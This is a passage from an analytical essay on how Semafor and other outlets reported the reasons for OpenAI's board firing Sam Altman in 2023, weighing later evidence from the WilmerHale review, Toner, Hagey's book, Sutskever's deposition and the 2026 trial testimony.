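Lovely also accused Semafor of failing to disclose an interest. The article discussed Bankman-Fried's prominent role in EA but did not mention that he had been Semafor's largest outside investor, providing $10 million of the $25 million it raised before its launch. The omission stood out because the article did note that he and other EA donors had backed a prediction market, a site where people bet on future events. Tallinn had cited the site as evidence that the crisis was bad for AI risk.

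This criticism is fair, but it is weak evidence that the article was slanted. Bankman-Fried had been convicted of fraud by then, and Semafor had no obvious reason to protect him or to attack EA on his behalf. It had been the first to report that early employees of his trading firm, Alameda Research, tried to force him out in 2018. But readers should have been able to judge that for themselves, which would have taken only one sentence in the article.

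Lovely later wrote for Semafor as a freelancer despite the dispute. Lovely's 2026 article, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, covered internal OpenAI messages and included a "Garrison's view" section.

### Inexperience as an explanation

The opinion in the 21 November article is Matsakis's alone, although Lovely attributed the argument to "the journalists". Matsakis thought the EA movement itself produced people who were bad at running things. She wrote of its "strange detachment from practical expertise" and, in the same passage, compared message boards with boardrooms. Two days earlier Albergotti had also called for more experience on the board, but he thought it lacked a particular kind of director and did not mention EA.

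Matsakis's version is harder to defend. D'Angelo and Sutskever, half of the group that fired Altman, held senior posts at multi-billion-dollar companies they had co-founded. Lovely asked how two effective altruists could have made them incompetent. Lovely agreed that the directors had botched the firing and that EA would benefit from more respect for experience, but thought it was a stretch to put most of the blame on the movement.

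Lovely found a closer parallel in the 2018 revolt at Alameda, where employees who were also aligned with EA tried to remove Bankman-Fried over his dishonesty and reckless risk-taking. They had no power to dismiss him, so they resigned together. OpenAI's directors formally had that power, but it was not enough against a popular chief executive backed by Microsoft. On this account, even very experienced directors might have lost.

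INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call* likewise complained that too much commentary treated the crisis as a contest between types of people, such as "doomers" and greedy capitalists, when the weakness was in the company's governance. That complaint applies less to Albergotti's column than to Matsakis's, because Albergotti also blamed the structure and the shrinking board. In his reporting, Altman is also partly responsible for the board's inexperience, since he had insisted that Hoffman leave.

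## Why the board fired Altman: the reports and the later evidence

Inexperience may explain why the firing went so badly, but not why the directors wanted Altman gone. From the night of the firing until 29 November, Albergotti reported on their reasons, and he learned more about what hadn't caused the firing than about its actual cause.

### Semafor's reports in November

Semafor's first report, on Altman's venture fund, left open whether the fund had anything to do with the firing. Altman apparently did not expect to be fired, since he had been in good spirits that week and had gone to an industry gathering on the Wednesday. One of the board's complaints later turned out to concern a different fund, which Altman had not told the directors he owned.

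On the Saturday, Albergotti published the Lightcap memo and noted that it "struck a different tone" from the board's statement. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candour, whereas the memo described a "breakdown in communication", which could be anybody's fault. Lightcap wrote that management could say "definitively" that the board had not acted because of malfeasance or OpenAI's financial, business, safety, security or privacy practices. He knew this from talking to the directors after the announcement, so the memo is second-hand evidence of their reasons.

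The safety explanation became more dramatic over the following week, when Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Reuters suggested that Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), an AI model that could solve basic maths problems, might have played a part in the firing.

On 29 November, the person who told Semafor that the board had not acted over the technology's risks or the pace of progress also said that the directors never received a letter about Q*. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* had reported the same about the letter two days earlier. Both outlets relied on unnamed people, possibly the same ones. The denial covers only the letter, and Sutskever, who was a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, would have known about an important research result without one.

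Employees had heard similar denials and were not reassured. A senior staff member told Semafor that they were "still in the dark about a lot of things" and that management had repeatedly told them the dispute was not about AI safety without saying what it was about. Some employees had looked for jobs at competitors even after it was clear that Altman would return, and the AI company Cohere had received several inquiries. During the crisis, OpenAI had locked the research team's laptops for fear that someone would copy its code.

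Albergotti wrote in "Reed's view" that something had caused the board to fire Altman and that "whatever that something was, it hasn't been resolved". Potential investors and employees now had to take that into account. OpenAI still had GPT-4, the best model on the market, but few of its business customers used its models exclusively, and Meta's free Llama 2 was cheaper and faster. Albergotti thought OpenAI's advantage over its competitors had rested largely on mystique, some of which it had just lost. Under "Room for Disagreement", the article cited Jeff Beer of Fast Company, who thought the public praise for Altman might leave OpenAI's brand stronger than ever.

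Investors were nervous only briefly. By spring 2025 OpenAI had raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. But the column shows that Albergotti's view of the cause had changed. Eight days earlier he had told Marketplace that the disagreement was about AI safety, while in the column he gave no cause and did not mention the interview.

### The case for a fight over safety

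Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel made the fullest case that the firing came from a conflict between safety and commerce, in The Atlantic on 19 November. They had talked to ten current and former OpenAI employees, and they called the firing the "culmination of a power struggle between the company's two ideological extremes", a passage The Week quoted in *How OpenAI went from an altruistic nonprofit to typical Big Tech startup*.

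In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *The Saga at OpenAI*, Hao traced the firing to a split within the company. Its structure, a for-profit company under a nonprofit, attracted some employees who wanted to build and sell products and others who believed that the nonprofit could stop sales if it had to. When ChatGPT reached 100 million users, both groups thought its success proved them right. The first group saw how much money the technology could make, while the second saw people using it in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways and wanted to slow down. The split spread to the leadership, with Altman and Brockman on one side and Sutskever on the other, and the board eventually fired Altman.

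This account of the tensions inside OpenAI is plausible, but it is weakest in explaining why those tensions led four directors, three of whom did not work there, to vote to fire Altman. When Hendrix asked on 22 November whether the reason for the firing was still unknown, Hao answered, "We have no idea, absolutely no idea," and added that it was unclear who was driving the stories in the press.

The timing also fits poorly, because Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for a year or more. His doubts therefore date back to about the time ChatGPT came out, before its success could have driven the two groups apart.

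### OpenAI's review and the directors' reply

The independent review that Altman had agreed to began on 8 December 2023, when a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the report itself.

WilmerHale concluded that the board fired Altman because of a loss of trust between him and the directors. It said the decision had nothing to do with the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the company's pace of development, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. Lightcap had ruled out similar causes four months earlier.

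WilmerHale also concluded that the board's statement of 17 November accurately described its decision and reasons. This supports the candour explanation only as an account of what the directors believed. According to the summary, the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal". They had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to answer. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) reported that Bret Taylor, now the board's chair, told reporters the old board had acted in good faith.

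OpenAI paid for this review, chose what to publish and had an obvious interest in telling customers that nobody had doubted the safety of its products. Toner and McCauley, directors it had pushed out, had no such interest, but they also complained about Altman's honesty and not about a dangerous product. Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024) quoted their joint response to the review: "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable."

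Toner went further in a podcast interview that May. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she denied that a technical advance had frightened the directors. She said Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. By her account, he always had an innocent-sounding explanation, but all four directors eventually decided that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment.

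OpenAI and Toner disagreed about whether Altman deserved to lose his job, but both denied that the board had acted out of fear of the technology. I find their agreement on this more convincing than either denial alone.

But according to an online summary of the interview, Toner also said Altman had given the board false information about OpenAI's formal safety processes on multiple occasions. This does not necessarily contradict WilmerHale, because directors can have no objection to any product and still doubt what the chief executive tells them about how the company checks its products.

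### How the complaints reached the board

Much of the detail came out in 2025, when the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who had interviewed dozens of insiders, published an excerpt from her book about Altman. According to Al-Sibai's account of it in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, a director learned by chance in the summer of 2023 that something was odd about the OpenAI Startup Fund, and the board eventually found out that Altman owned it. Soon afterwards, Sutskever phoned Toner and suggested that she talk to Mira Murati.

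Murati told Toner that Altman had brought someone from human resources to their one-to-one meetings for weeks, until she promised not to share certain information with the board. Murati and Sutskever then sent the independent directors files of evidence. On 16 November the four directors voted on a video call to fire Altman.

Murati's role may also explain why the board said so little. In *OpenAI #12*, the commentator thezvi inferred from Hagey's account that the directors kept quiet largely to protect Murati as their source. Yet they did not tell her why they had fired Altman, even when they made her interim chief executive, and she later signed the letter demanding his return.

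These are the main complaints in Toner's interview, Hagey's excerpt and the later testimony.

| What Altman reportedly did | Who described it | About a safety check? |
|---|---|---|
| Launched ChatGPT without telling the board first | Toner, Hagey | Not directly |
| Told the board that a safety committee had approved three GPT-4 enhancements, when it had approved one | Hagey | Yes |
| Kept from the board a Microsoft test of GPT-4 in India that the committee had not approved | Hagey | Yes |
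| Did not tell the board that he owned the $175 million Startup Fund | Toner, Hagey | No |
| Told Sutskever, falsely, that McCauley wanted Toner off the board | Hagey | No |
| Told Murati, falsely, that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the committee's review | Hagey, Sutskever | Yes |
| Told Sutskever and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run | Sutskever | No |

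Altman responded to some of this, saying that he did not benefit from the Startup Fund and that his ownership was a temporary arrangement for tax reasons.

The complaint about McCauley is harder to classify than it appears in the table. The argument began with a paper Toner co-wrote in October 2023, which compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. But the directors' complaint was that Altman had lied about McCauley to get rid of Toner, a critic. thezvi thought that alone justified firing him.

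### Sutskever's testimony

Sutskever gave his deposition in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, one or more of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him to collect screenshots. On the first page of the resulting memo, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared it would leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". He thought the right response was to fire Altman.

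When Sutskever said this, he still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he was not obviously hostile to it.

The deposition also shows how little Sutskever had checked. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He had written that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, a claim he heard from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't speak to several other people named in the memo because, he said, "it didn't occur to me". Much of the case against Altman therefore goes back to Murati, so Hagey's excerpt, Sutskever's memo and Murati's own statements are not three independent sources for the same events.

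Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience, much as Albergotti had in his column about Hoffman. Platformer's sources had given another reason for the hurry, saying that once the directors had a majority, they wanted to act before Altman found out and could organise against them.

Two episodes in the deposition give some support to the safety-versus-commerce reading. Sutskever recalled that when executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Over that weekend, the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy about this, but recalled that the others were "a lot more supportive". Practical obstacles quickly ended the talks.

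Both episodes suggest that some directors cared more about the mission than about OpenAI's survival as a company. But both took place after the board had fired Altman, when OpenAI was about to lose its staff, so they are better evidence of what the directors were willing to risk than of why they fired him.

### The 2026 investigation and trial

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker. They drew on Sutskever's memos and on more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, kept while at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) presented the investigation as a question of whether people close to Altman trusted him. Tech Brew summarised it as a case that OpenAI had abandoned its founding commitment to safety. Amodei had left well before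 the crisis, so his notes show that doubts about Altman were old, but they don't show what decided the 2023 vote.

Testimony the following month, at the trial in Musk's lawsuit, dealt more directly with the vote. In video testimony reported by Fortune (2026), Toner said that the firing had "no one single cause" and that the directors had discussed "a pattern of behavior" among themselves. She said the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Sutskever confirmed what he had written in his memo.

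Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reported that she also repeated under oath that Altman had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review. Murati, the directors' main witness, had by then publicly made complaints that the directors would not describe in November 2023.

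### The three GPT-4 enhancements

The complaint about GPT-4 fits both readings, so it helps show how they differ. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee that reviewed the safety of new models and features. According to Hagey, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that this committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

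Directors do not test models. They rely on the committee to judge whether a feature is safe enough and on the chief executive to tell them what the committee decided. If he tells them that all three features have passed, they have no reason to question or delay the other two. The complaint is therefore about safety as well as candour, because the board loses its oversight of those two features even if both turn out to be harmless.

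If Altman had instead told the directors that only one enhancement had approval and that he wanted to release all three anyway, they would have had an open argument about speed and safety. Whether or not they agreed to the release, they could not have accused him of misleading them. Nothing in the later evidence suggests that they would have fired him over such an argument.

The directors also believed Altman had misled them about the Startup Fund, which was unrelated to safety. Concern about his candour therefore explains more of what they did than concern about safety does. Safety helps to explain why they took his lack of candour so seriously. At most software companies, a wrong report about an internal approval would be a lapse in management, but OpenAI's board had been set up to oversee this kind of decision.

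The incident happened about a year before the firing, so it cannot have been the immediate trigger. Altman may have misunderstood or misremembered what the committee decided, and a single wrong statement would not show that he lied. The directors' case depended on many such incidents.

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo shows how hard it was for them to be sure. Murati had asked the lawyer, who denied saying the model could skip the review. Sutskever put the episode in his memo without speaking to the lawyer himself. Two years later he testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the committee, or whether Altman had wanted it to, though he had thought he knew at the time.
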